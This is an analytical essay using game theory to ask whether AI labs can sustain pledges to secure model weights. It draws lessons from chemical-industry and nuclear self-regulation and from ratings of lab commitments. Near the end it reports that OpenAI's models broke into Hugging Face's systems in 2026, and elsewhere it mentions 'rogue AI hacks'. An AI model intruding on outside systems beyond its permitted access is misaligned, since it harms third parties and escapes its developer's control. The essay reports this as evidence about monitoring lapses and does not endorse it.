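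Two labs may also disagree about the evidence, because each hears different rumours from recruits and suppliers. *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette, 2019) compared exact information about each other's moves, noisy information that both players saw, and noisy information that each saw privately. Players sustained cooperation in all three cases, and noise made them more lenient.

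These results are encouraging for labs that can get noisy but useful evidence, but less so for hidden shortfalls, because in most of these experiments a defection immediately changed what the partner saw. Players who received no information cooperated less than strangers who met only once.

### When the race may end

The labs' δ is their patience multiplied by the chance that no lab gains a decisive lead before the next period. Once a lab has such a lead, its rivals can no longer punish it for past violations.

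Suppose each period is a quarter, patience is 0.97, and a rival needs four quarters to notice a shortfall. The pledge can then hold only if δ is at least about 0.80. If the chance that somebody gains a decisive lead is 10% a quarter, δ is 0.97 × 0.9 = 0.87 and the pledge can hold. If that chance is 25%, δ is 0.97 × 0.75 = 0.73 and each lab does better by skimping.

The table gives the highest quarterly chance of a decisive lead at which the pledge can still hold. The last column gives the highest chance at which keeping the pledge is also risk-dominant. In the experiments, risk dominance was a better guide to whether people cooperated.

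| Time to notice a shortfall | Pledge can hold | Keeping is risk-dominant |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | Up to 59% | Up to 36% |
| Two quarters | Up to 35% | Up to 18% |
| Four quarters | Up to 18% | Up to 8% |
| Eight quarters | Up to 8% | Up to 3% |

At a 10% chance and a four-quarter delay, for example, the pledge can hold, but only if each lab is at least 58% sure that its rival is keeping it. Labs that already trust each other could keep the pledge, but those that start with no idea what the others will do would skimp on security.

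Recent forecasts fall within the range where detection delay can decide whether a pledge survives. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a post by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Spread evenly from November 2026, when the post was published, to the end of 2027, this is roughly 9–21% a quarter. If such an AI gave its developer a decisive lead and violations took four quarters to detect, a pledge would survive at the low end of this range and fail at the high end. If detection took two quarters, the pledge could survive throughout the range.

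The forecasts may be wrong, and the first lab to build such an AI may not gain a decisive lead if others are only months behind. Lifland and colleagues also expect an AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of arrival that year at a little below 50%. An agreement to slow development would keep the contest undecided for longer and so also make the security pledge easier to sustain.

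Labs may be more tempted to skimp on security as the end approaches. If a head start becomes worth 9 instead of 5, a pledge with a four-quarter delay needs a δ of 0.90. The labs' δ is lower than that even if the chance of a decisive lead is only 10%. But Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the recipe for training an AI that replaces human researchers, and maybe its weights. That risk would give each lab a stronger self-interested reason to invest in security.

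A known end date would be worse for a pledge than an uncertain one. Lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Game Theory* (2010) show why cooperation breaks down in a prisoner's dilemma with a fixed number of rounds. Nobody has a reason to cooperate in the last round, so nobody can be punished there for defecting in the round before, and so on back to the start. People don't follow this reasoning all the way, but Dal Bó and Fréchette report that cooperation typically collapses near the end of fixed-length games. With a four-quarter detection delay, a lab that knew when the race would end could skimp on security throughout the last year before any rival could respond.

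### Retaliation in short and long races

*Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) reached a similar conclusion with an earlier version of the race model that Han's group later used to study voluntary commitments. In this version, some companies always take precautions, some never do, and some take them in the first round and then copy their rival's previous move. Skipping precautions makes a company 1.5 times as fast, as in the later version, and the winner gets 10,000.

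When the race takes 100 rounds and the risk of disaster from skipping precautions throughout is 75%, reckless companies make up 81% of the population in the long run, although all would do better if everyone were careful. When the race takes a million rounds, the share of reckless companies is only 13% or 20%, depending on how easily others find out about unsafe work.

Retaliation fails in the short race because it comes too late. A company that copies its rival is careful in the first round, so a reckless rival gets half a step ahead. Both then move at the same speed, and the reckless company keeps its lead and takes the whole prize. In the long race, the prize averages only 0.01 a round, so a reckless company loses more from the end of its rival's cooperation in all the later rounds than it gains by winning.

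Predictions can therefore also weaken a pledge. Han and colleagues suggest that advertising human-level AI as imminent might speed up the race and lead companies to take fewer precautions. Labs that believed the November forecasts would have a lower δ even if the forecasts turned out wrong.

The long-race result is less reassuring for security than it looks, partly because Han and colleagues' model assumes that a company always knows what its rival did and can always retaliate. They report that copying the rival works even when monitoring is poor, but poor monitoring in their model only makes a reckless company less likely to lose its income for the round. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft on technology races, also object that this approach doesn't model strategic choice and assumes that natural selection can weed out unsafe developers. Executives in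 a single race can reason about what their rivals will do next, but the race will be over before selection can work on them.

### Punishments that labs can carry out

All the calculations for the labs assume that a lab punishes a rival that skimps on security by lowering its own. This threat is credible in one sense, because a lab whose rival skimps gets −3 by keeping the pledge and 0 by skimping too. But by skimping, the lab also gives up the 3 a period that each would get if both cooperated again, and it gives thieves a second easy target. With six labs, this punishment also hurts the four rivals that kept the pledge.

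A lab may also be unable to save much by dropping its security. If it has already spent 3 of the 4 that security costs on buildings and hardware, it gets 0 next to a careless rival whether it stays secure or skimps, so its threat to retaliate by dropping security is empty. Paying in advance also removes the temptation to cheat, as with the signatories that had already paid for part of their security. The threat of retaliation therefore matters most for protections that take time every day, such as approvals and limits on outgoing data.

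Labs can drop those protections in an afternoon but may need months or years to restore full security, because staff leave and new hardware takes time to plan. This makes a false alarm more harmful. In the example with temporary punishment, four periods of mutual skimping were enough, and the arrangement was worth 2.3. If the labs needed another eight periods to rebuild, it would be worth only 1.8.

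Harsh punishments are also hard to sustain because both sides would like to call them off. Once a rival has apologised and fixed its security, both labs gain by resuming cooperation immediately. A rival that expects this has less to fear from skimping on security. Dal Bó and Fréchette describe an experiment by Embrey and colleagues that tested whether the desire to call off punishments limits cooperation. Players rarely settled for the medium level of effort the theory predicted, but they did use more forgiving strategies when it predicted short punishments.

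A more precise punishment would be to exclude the careless lab from the information that the others share about attacks. This leaves everyone else's security in place, but it also means the excluded lab keeps gaining 2 a period by skimping. If its rivals notice after one period and δ is 0.9, the shared information must be worth at least 2.2 a period to deter skimping. If they take four periods to notice, it must be worth about 3. In both cases the information would have to be worth more than half of what security costs, which seems a lot to expect.

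Exclusion also further weakens the security of a lab that is already vulnerable. If a state is about to attack the excluded lab using a method the other labs recognise, those labs have good reason to warn it, since the state may need to steal only one lab's model. They could withhold routine reports and still send urgent warnings, but this would make exclusion an even milder punishment.

Sharing knowledge has one advantage over paying a rival to hold back. In Stafford and Trager's model, a leading country shares some of its discoveries with a country that is behind, which in return stays out of the most dangerous part of the race. If the leader paid in money instead, it could stop paying once the other country was too far behind to catch up, and a rival that foresaw this would refuse the deal. Shared knowledge keeps the weaker country close enough to resume racing, so the leader has a continuing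 reason to honour the agreement. Stafford and Trager find that such a deal can work even when neither side can monitor the other perfectly.

A security pledge depends on a similar balance between labs. A leading lab cares whether a rival protects its weights only if the rival's models are nearly as good, since thieves would otherwise have little reason to steal them. Once the leader is far enough ahead, the rival can no longer hurt the leader much by lowering its own security. Only customers, investors or governments could then punish the leader for breaking its pledge.

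## What reputation adds, and what other industries show

Customers, employees, investors, insurers and governments can also punish a lab for breaking its pledge. A rival that punishes with a trigger strategy harms itself by dropping its own security. Moving to another lab is a much smaller sacrifice for a customer, and it doesn't make anyone's models easier to steal.

### How large the penalty must be

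Suppose outsiders discover a lab's shortfall with probability d, and that discovery costs the lab L in lost contracts, recruits or fines. Skimping then costs the lab dL on average, whatever its rival does. In the prisoner's dilemma with g = 5, the payoffs become:

| Average penalty dL | Keep, rival keeps | Skimp, rival keeps | Keep, rival skimps | Skimp, rival skimps | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
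| 0 | 3 | 5 | −3 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | −3 | −1 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 2.5 | 3 | 2.5 | −3 | −2.5 | Assurance game |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | −3 | −4 | Harmony |

The dilemma becomes an assurance game once dL exceeds 2, and a harmony game once it exceeds 3. Between those values, a lab does best to cooperate only if it is confident enough that its rival will too. The confidence it needs falls from 90% at dL = 2.1 to 50% at 2.5.

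If outsiders discover one shortfall in ten, L must exceed 20 to turn the dilemma into an assurance game. That is nearly seven times the payoff of 3 that each lab gets in a period when both keep the pledge. If outsiders discover half of the shortfalls, L only has to exceed 4.

If the labs are in the assurance game with g = 1, a much smaller penalty is enough. An average penalty of 0.5 lowers the confidence each lab needs from 60% to 50%, which requires an L of only 5 when d = 0.1.

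In the earlier example, skipping one security control gained OpenAI $1.4 billion, or 0.1% of its value. If the chance of discovery is one in ten, getting caught would have to cost about $14 billion, or 1% of its value, to offset that gain. A scandal could plausibly cost that much. But a bigger penalty also gives a lab more reason to hide its shortfalls, and if hiding them halves the chance of discovery, the penalty has to double.

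### Who would punish a lab

Customers may care less about stolen weights than about most product failures. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* compares AI with goods that the testing company UL certifies. Faults in those goods usually injure the buyers, so buyers want strict tests, whereas much of the risk from advanced AI falls on people who never agreed to it. A company that uses a lab's model to write software can still use the same model after a thief copies the weights. It might still leave the lab if it fears that the thief also took its data.

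Investors lose money if a scandal drives customers away, but they may gain if a lab skips a control to release a model sooner and nobody finds out. They therefore tend to punish a lab for getting caught rather than for the shortfall.

Employees know the most, and they mainly help by raising d. California's Senate Bill 53 lets them report violations, or specific and substantial dangers from catastrophic risks, to the state's attorney general. However, Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed which employees the law protects.

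### Keeping a pledge in order to pass as sincere

Reputation can also restrain a lab that doesn't care about keeping its promises. As the previous section explained, cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma should unravel if everyone knows when the game will end. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues showed in *Rational cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1982) that players may cooperate anyway if they are unsure about one another's motives, options or behaviour.

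For example, suppose two labs with the g = 5 payoffs know that their race will last six quarters, and each learns after every quarter what the other did. Lab B thinks there is a 60% chance that Lab A is sincere, meaning that A keeps the pledge until it sees B skimp. In fact, A cares only about its own payoff.

| Quarter | Lab A | Lab B | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | Keeps | Keeps | 3 each quarter | 3 each quarter |
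| 5 | Skimps | Keeps | 5 | −3 |
| 6 | Skimps | Skimps | 0 | 0 |

Lab A behaves well for four quarters because skimping would reveal its motives. If it skimped in the fourth quarter, it would get 5 and then nothing, whereas waiting a quarter gets it 3 and then 5.

B can work out that a selfish A would do this, but it still keeps the pledge in the fifth quarter because A may be sincere. B's expected payoff over the last two quarters is 3.6 if it keeps the pledge in the fifth and 3 if it skimps. If B had known A's motives from the start, both labs would have got 0 in every quarter.

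This pattern requires B to think A is at least 50% likely to be sincere. In longer races, B can think sincerity less likely and cooperation can still last for part of the time. Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the theory in experiments and found that it seemed to predict behaviour well.

A government agency that buys from a lab is in much the same position as B. It can benefit from a selfish lab's good behaviour for years, but it can't learn from that behaviour whether the lab is sincere. Selfish and sincere labs start to behave differently only near the end, when the models are most dangerous.

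### Looking secure and being secure

The selfish lab in the example has to keep its pledge because its rival sees what it does. If outsiders see only part of a lab's security, a selfish lab can pass as sincere by getting that part right.

Suppose a lab can buy a certificate or run checks on its contractors, and each costs 1. The certificate wins customers worth 2 and lowers the yearly chance of theft by one percentage point. The checks lower it by five points, but customers never hear of them, and the lab values the extra safety at only 0.5. The lab will buy the certificate and skip the checks, although the checks would prevent five times as many thefts.

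A lab that fears for its reputation may also prefer not to look for thefts. Better monitoring finds more of them, and each one could become a scandal.

Customers who can't see a lab's security may punish it for thefts instead, which also hurts labs that kept their pledges. In the earlier figures, a careful lab has a 2% yearly chance of theft and a careless lab has a 10% chance. If every theft becomes public, a lab with g = 5 will keep its pledge when its rival does only if it would lose more than 25 from a theft, because the eight-point difference in risk then lowers its expected yearly loss by more than 2. A careful lab would still lose about 0.5 a year on average, despite its precautions.

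Against state hackers, careful labs might suffer a theft in 9% of years and careless ones in 10%. The penalty would then have to exceed 200, and a careful lab would lose 18 a year on average, six times what it gains when both labs keep their pledges. Punishing a lab for lacking the protections it promised would be fairer and more effective, but customers seldom find out whether a lab has them.

### Liability for false claims about security

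Regulators and courts are better placed to find out, because they can demand a company's records. According to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, Senate Bill 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a developer's models, how the developer manages that risk, and whether it follows its own framework. A large developer that makes such a statement or doesn't comply with its framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to the California Legislature's analysis.

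That is less than a thousandth of the $1.4 billion in the example, so the fine alone would not deter a large lab even if the state were certain to impose it. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments cut the maximum from $10 million and exempted false statements that a developer made reasonably and in good faith. They also limited some types of reportable incident to those that cause harm, so a developer doesn't have to report a theft of weights as a critical safety incident unless it leads to death or injury.

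The hypothetical lab with eight people on a team planned for twenty would be hard to prosecute, because all four of its published statements were true. A prosecutor could argue that it misled people by advertising a second approver who approves everything. The case would be much easier if the lab's framework had promised twenty people, but a lab that foresees this will leave the number out.

The state also has to learn of the violation. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) takes a more favourable view, saying that the law trusts companies to design their own practices but empowers government bodies to verify their claims. These descriptions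 can both be accurate if the state can check but does not do so routinely.

The law's scope is narrow in other ways. Pho (2026) reported in September, in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, that the law didn't cover an incident in which OpenAI's AI hacked into outside systems. But New York and Illinois also have laws on safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

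Older federal laws cover false security claims in any industry. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers. In 2020 the video-call company Zoom settled the commission's allegations that it had overstated how well it encrypted calls. Zoom paid no fine, but it had to set up a security programme and let outsiders assess it.

Securities law protects investors from misleading statements, so it matters more to a lab that sells shares to the public, as Anthropic proposes to do in its prospectus. The best-known test concerned SolarWinds, a software company that Russian hackers had used to reach its customers. The Securities and Exchange Commission sued SolarWinds in 2023, partly over how its website described its security. A judge dismissed most of the case in 2024 but let the claim about the website continue. The commission dropped the case in November 2025.

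The SolarWinds case suggests that a company can face a fraud claim over a published security statement, but that enforcement depends on who runs the regulator. Shareholders can also sue, usually after bad news has lowered the share price. Courts take specific statements more seriously than vague boasts, so promising to reach SL3 is legally riskier than promising "robust" security. This risk makes precise pledges more credible, but it also gives labs a reason to avoid making them.

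### What a breach can cost

The credit-reporting company Equifax paid unusually heavily for a breach. In 2017, hackers stole its data on about 147 million people. Its shares fell by about a third within ten days, though they recovered most of the loss within two years. In 2019 it agreed to pay between $575 million and $700 million to settle with federal agencies and states. The upper figure was about 4% of the company's value before the breach.

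A lab that expected to lose 4% of its value if caught would have enough reason not to skip the control in the OpenAI example, even if the chance of discovery were one in ten. But most breaches cost companies far less, and Equifax had lost the personal data of people who could claim compensation. People harmed by a stolen AI model might be impossible to identify, or might not be harmed until years later. No theft of a leading lab's weights has been publicly confirmed, so nobody can say whether the lab's customers would leave or its shares would fall.

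### When one firm's failure damages all

A scandal at one lab could also make the public distrust the others. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, notes that a whole industry often shares the harm from one firm's failure. This gives firms a reason to regulate themselves jointly, but it can weaken each firm's own reason to behave well.

Suppose a scandal causes a total loss of 30, outsiders discover one shortfall in ten, and there are six labs. If the guilty lab bears the whole loss, it loses 3 on average by skimping, which is enough to deter it when its rivals are careful. If the loss falls equally on all six, the guilty lab loses only 0.5 on average and will skimp. Each of the other five loses 5 whenever a scandal breaks, so they would all like to stop the skimping but may have no way to do so.

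Trade associations have typically imposed environmental codes where citizens and governments thought an industry lacked self-control, was untrustworthy or was inherently unsafe, according to Nash, who has studied such codes. American chemical companies and nuclear operators both had this kind of reputation in the 1980s. The chemical companies relied on a code with almost no penalties, while the nuclear operators inspected one another and were backed by a regulator.

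### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990, and most people did not distinguish one company from another. In 1989 the industry's main trade association, which came to have about 180 members, launched Responsible Care in the United States. Every member had to adopt the programme's ten principles and six codes, which included more than 100 management practices.

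King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), point out that the codes required certain practices but set no targets for results. A member had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but could decide by how much. Each company assessed its own progress, and no outsider had to check it. The association, whose approach one of its board members called a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", had never expelled a member for falling short.

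King and Lenox compared pollution from 3,606 plants between 1987 and 1996, using reports that plants had to file with the government. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and adjusted for the size and type of each plant. Members polluted more than comparable non-members at first, and they improved no faster afterwards. In one analysis members improved more slowly, but that result was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox adjusted for lasting differences between companies.

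The industry as a whole cut its toxic emissions by nearly half over the period. After 1990, improvement sped up among non-members but not among members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to companies outside it. They also warn that membership can be a "smoke screen" that makes good and bad companies look alike. But members may have reported their emissions more accurately, which would make them look worse than they were.

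A later study with data up to 2001 found a worse result. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%, using statistical methods intended to separate the programme's effect from differences between the companies that joined and those that didn't. Plants in the sample were cutting pollution by about 4% a year, so the estimated increase was equivalent to roughly four years of progress.

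The same two economists estimated in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013) that membership in the programme prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69%. A different method gave a reduction of 0.66 accidents, less than a quarter as large.

One plausible reason for the difference is that an accident injures a company's own workers and stops production, whereas pollution mostly harms other people. In the notation used for the labs, accident prevention has a large private gain *a*, so a code can help by spreading good methods among companies that already want them. Theft of model weights is like an accident if the thief sells the model to the lab's competitors, because the lab itself is harmed, but it is like pollution if a spy agency uses the model against other people.

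The association later added outside checks. In 2002 an industry representative told the Duke Chronicle that the association had replaced its old codes and introduced a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. From 2005, the association also required every member to have accredited auditors certify its Responsible Care management system.

Third-party certification made little measurable difference in two studies of voluntary industry programs. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible average effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants.

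In a 2013 draft, Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado had expected certification to reduce pollution, but two facts they report may help explain the lack of an effect. Auditors checked whether a company had a system for managing its environmental performance, not how much it polluted. And by 2002, government rules already covered 75% of the programme's original activities, up from 13% in 1988, so the programme had less to add. The studies are therefore a warning about inspecting the wrong thing, not proof that outside inspection is useless. An auditor would repeat the chemical industry's mistake by certifying that a lab had the insider-threat programme the White House pledge requires without testing whether an insider could get the weights out.

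### The nuclear operators' institute

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Nine months later, the American nuclear industry created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to improve safety at every plant. The political scientist Joseph Rees described its surprising success in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to the risk that an accident at the worst plant could ruin even the best operators.

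INPO describes how it works in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026. It sets standards that often exceed legal requirements, and its inspectors visit each plant about every two years. Many of the inspectors are on loan from other operators. They watch crews respond to simulated emergencies, look for weaknesses in everything from maintenance to leadership, and give the plant an overall rating from 1 to 5.

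The operator's chief executive hears the result in person. Around 2010, INPO's president also met privately once a year with the chief executives of all the operators and showed them every plant's rating. Any chief executive whose plant had received a 4, the second-worst rating, had to explain it to the others at the meeting. Plants can still use INPO's systems to compare their performance with the whole industry's, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026).

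A bad rating can also cost an operator money, because the operators' mutual insurer receives INPO's reports and the evaluations affect insurance rates. As Reddy explains in an essay on insurance and AI, the Price-Anderson Act gives operators a further financial reason to watch their peers, because it requires all of them to contribute after a major accident at any plant.

INPO can suspend a member that refuses to improve, but its most serious threat is to involve the government. If INPO learns that an operator has broken federal rules and not reported it, it must make sure the Nuclear Regulatory Commission finds out.

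INPO showed its influence at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant in the 1980s. Its inspectors reported serious safety problems, including employees asleep at work, and were dissatisfied with the company's response. The commission ordered the plant to shut down. INPO then criticised the company's recovery plan so harshly that several top executives lost their jobs.

American plants now produce more than 90% of the power they could, and their accident rates and radiation doses are near record lows. It is hard to say how much of this INPO achieved, because every operator has always belonged to it and the regulator was also pushing for safety throughout. In the chemical industry, by contrast, researchers could compare members with non-members. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has also questioned whether a body that the industry pays for can be impartial.

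King and Lenox, drawing on Rees, attribute INPO's success partly to conditions that the chemical industry lacked. The nuclear industry had fewer companies, regulation limited competition between them, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". After BP's Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a White House commission considered a similar body for oil drilling. Its co-chairman said that any such body would have to supplement strong federal regulation (Claims Journal, 2010).

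Limited competition puts both g and l close to 0 in the model, since a utility in Ohio gains no customers when one in Florida shuts a reactor for repairs. If the other values stay at c = 4, a = 2 and s = 5, the operators are in an assurance game, and each needs to be only 40% sure of the others. Any average penalty above 2 then turns the game into harmony. INPO's record is therefore good evidence that peer inspection works when firms have little to gain from one another's caution and a regulator backs it. It is much weaker evidence about firms in a prisoner's dilemma.

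### What AI labs share with these industries

| | Nuclear operators | Chemical companies in the 1990s | AI labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms in the scheme | 22 today | About 180 | Twenty in the Seoul commitments, fewer at the front |
| Gain from a rival's delay | Small | Moderate | Possibly very large |
| Results that outsiders can measure | Shutdowns, radiation doses | Reported emissions | Very few |
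| Inspectors | Peers and a federal regulator | No mandatory outside inspectors | Mostly auditors whom the labs choose |
| Main penalties | Shutdown, higher premiums, disgrace among peers | Pressure from other members | Small state fines, perhaps lost business |
| Cost of one firm's failure to the rest | Shared by law | Through public opinion | Through public opinion |

There are few enough leading labs that their chief executives could meet in one room, as the nuclear executives do. The labs also employ many of the people who could inspect a lab competently. Every major lab except xAI already belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that coordinates risk management. But the forum has no legal authority, compulsory membership or government oversight, according to a proposal in Lawfare.

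Peer inspection would be harder among labs than among utilities. An OpenAI engineer inspecting how Anthropic guards its model weights could also learn how Anthropic's next model works. INPO forbids members to use what they learn for competitive advantage, but that rule is easier to follow when the inspector's employer sells electricity in another state. However, INPO reports that operators still share safety information where deregulation has made them competitors. Labs could reduce the problem by paying for permanent inspectors instead of borrowing one another's staff.

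Confidential ratings like INPO's suit the security of model weights better than public certification does. INPO shows its ratings to people who can act on them, including chief executives and insurers, but not to the public. A similar body for labs could rate their defences without revealing weaknesses to thieves. Customers would learn little from it, so insurers, governments and other labs would have to penalise weak security.

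The comparison has limits. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), which reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field, finds that critics of the analogy often cite differences between the two fields. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* is more hopeful, arguing from aviation and nuclear power that voluntary schemes can make good use of the labs' expertise. Two differences seem especially important for weight security. Nuclear operators created INPO after an accident that the whole country had watched, whereas a theft of weights may never become public. Nuclear executives also fear a poor rating largely because the regulator can close the plant, but no American regulator can close a lab for failing to reach SL3.

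## What the labs' conduct says about which reading fits

Outsiders can't see the labs' payoffs, but they can see some of what the labs do, and each game predicts different conduct.

| Situation | Harmony | Assurance game | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lab learns that its rivals are careful | It changes nothing | It raises its security, even without penalties | It changes nothing unless penalties follow |
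| An inspector offers to check | It has little to gain or lose | It agrees, to reassure its rivals | It delays, or limits what the inspector sees |
| A rival visibly improves its security | It copies what it would have bought anyway | It matches the rival | It copies only what outsiders can see |
| The pledge begins to slow the lab down | It keeps to the standard | It keeps to the standard if its rivals do | It loosens the standard |
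| Nobody outside can see a measure | It may do more than it promised | It does as much as it trusts its rivals to do | It does least here |

A lab with assurance-game payoffs will also skimp on security if it distrusts its rivals enough, so skimping alone can't show which of the two games the labs are in. The best evidence would be how a lab responds to good news about its rivals' security, but labs have had very little such news.

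### The White House pledge two years on

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the 15 companies that signed the 2023 pledge and Apple, which joined in 2024. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company got a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had met the indicator. Two researchers scored each of the 480 cases separately and agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

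The average company scored 53% overall, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Weight security had the lowest average of the eight commitments, at 17%, and eleven companies scored zero on it. The results section gives 22.9% because the table of scores gives Palantir full marks, although the text lists it among the zeros. The comparison table covers weight security and three other commitments, and separates the six companies that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum from the other ten. It counts Palantir as a zero on weight security.

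| Commitment | Forum members | Other signatories | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing information about risks | 83% | 35% | 53% |
| Reporting on models publicly | 81% | 54% | 64% |
| Rewarding outsiders who find flaws | 75% | 10% | 34% |
| Securing model weights | 44% | 0% | 17% |

At first sight, the labs' conduct fits a prisoner's dilemma. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which helps sell the models, but only Anthropic clearly had a programme to detect insider threats.

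However, the study measures what companies disclose, so a company that guarded its weights well but published nothing about it would score zero. Wang and colleagues point out that the companies had promised to secure their weights but not to publish how. Some signatories also develop few models of their own, so they have little to guard.

A lab may therefore stay silent either because it is careful and wants to hide its defences from thieves or because it is careless and wants to hide its weaknesses. Suppose 90% of careless labs and 80% of careful ones would publish nothing about insider threats. An observer who started with even odds should then think a silent lab is only 53% likely to be careless. If only half of the careful labs would publish nothing, that probability rises to 64%.

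There is some reason to prefer the higher figure. Each of the three indicators for weight security was met by at least one company, so Wang and colleagues think others could probably disclose more without making theft easier. For example, Anthropic said it had an insider-threat programme, and OpenAI and Microsoft said they controlled access to their research environments.

A company has no security reason to hide a reward for outsiders who find flaws, and it needs to advertise one. Yet eight of the sixteen companies scored zero on offering such rewards, which makes it harder to attribute all the low scores on weight security to caution about disclosure. The zeros also don't fit the prisoner's dilemma prediction especially well, since these companies fell short publicly. Some may simply have signed the pledge and given it little attention afterwards.

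The gap between forum members and other signatories is just as hard to interpret. Regular contact may have helped members trust one another, as the assurance reading predicts. But members also have the most valuable models, so they would have more reason to protect them whichever game the labs are playing.

### Ratings in 2025 and 2026

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks, published the latest edition of its *AI Safety Index*. A panel of seven experts graded nine companies using 37 indicators. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. None of the grades measures how well a company protects its model weights. The institute says it can't assess spending on this protection because companies rarely disclose it.

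The index includes some evidence on whether companies welcome scrutiny. Five of the nine answered its survey, but Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral did not and, for the first time, neither did xAI. Answering takes little effort, so a lab that wanted to reassure its rivals would probably do so. The silence of these four is therefore slight evidence against the assurance reading in their case. The other five companies' answers give it little support, because the survey asked about matters such as whistleblowing and outside testing rather than defences against theft.

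According to the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to danger thresholds. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presents this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement. The prisoner's dilemma reading predicts that standards will loosen as models approach the limits. But a lab in an assurance game would also drop a promise to act alone if it doubted that its rivals would pause too, and some of the companies made their new promises depend on what competitors do.

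The companies' more recent statements about pausing are similarly ambiguous. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. The institute notes that all three would require several well-funded companies, including Chinese ones, to stop at the same time on terms everyone could verify. A lab that wanted to pause but needed to be very sure its rivals would too would set the same conditions as a lab that expected nobody to meet them.

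AI Lab Watch (2025) did try to rate the highest level of security, and in July 2025 it gave Google DeepMind 5% and Anthropic 3% for preparing for extreme security, and the other five companies nothing. These scores are more than a year old, come from one person's project and have the same problem with secrecy, although the buildings and hardware that SL5 requires are harder to hide than an access log. At the top level, the scores fit a prisoner's dilemma, deadlock or an assurance game in which the labs don't yet trust each other, and they count against harmony.

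The report of 4 December 2026, the closest evidence to a measurement of actual protection, placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. If it is right, both have paid for a good deal of protection that customers can't see, which counts against a prisoner's dilemma at the lower levels. Anthropic disputes the report because the assessors had no inside access, but a lab that was confident of its security and wanted rivals to follow could give them that access. It is too early to tell whether Anthropic will.

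In July, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, OpenAI reported that it could have reacted sooner to prevent this, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Nobody stole OpenAI's weights, but a company that is slow to notice what its own models are doing on a network may also be slow to notice a thief. Outsiders seldom see a lab's monitoring, so the shortfall fits the prisoner's dilemma reading, but it fits ordinary error as well. OpenAI's admission is weak evidence of candour because the breach was already public.

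### Matching what rivals can see

Written policies and released models give a clearer test of whether labs match one another, because secrecy can't explain a failure to do so. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. A company that adopted the best practice found in any of the twelve for each criterion would get a little over half of the marks, about three times the median score.

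The labs have therefore copied the idea of a framework but left out many of the best parts of one another's documents. This is evidence against the simplest assurance reading, but weaker evidence against a version in which labs care about their rivals' actions and pay little attention to their documents.

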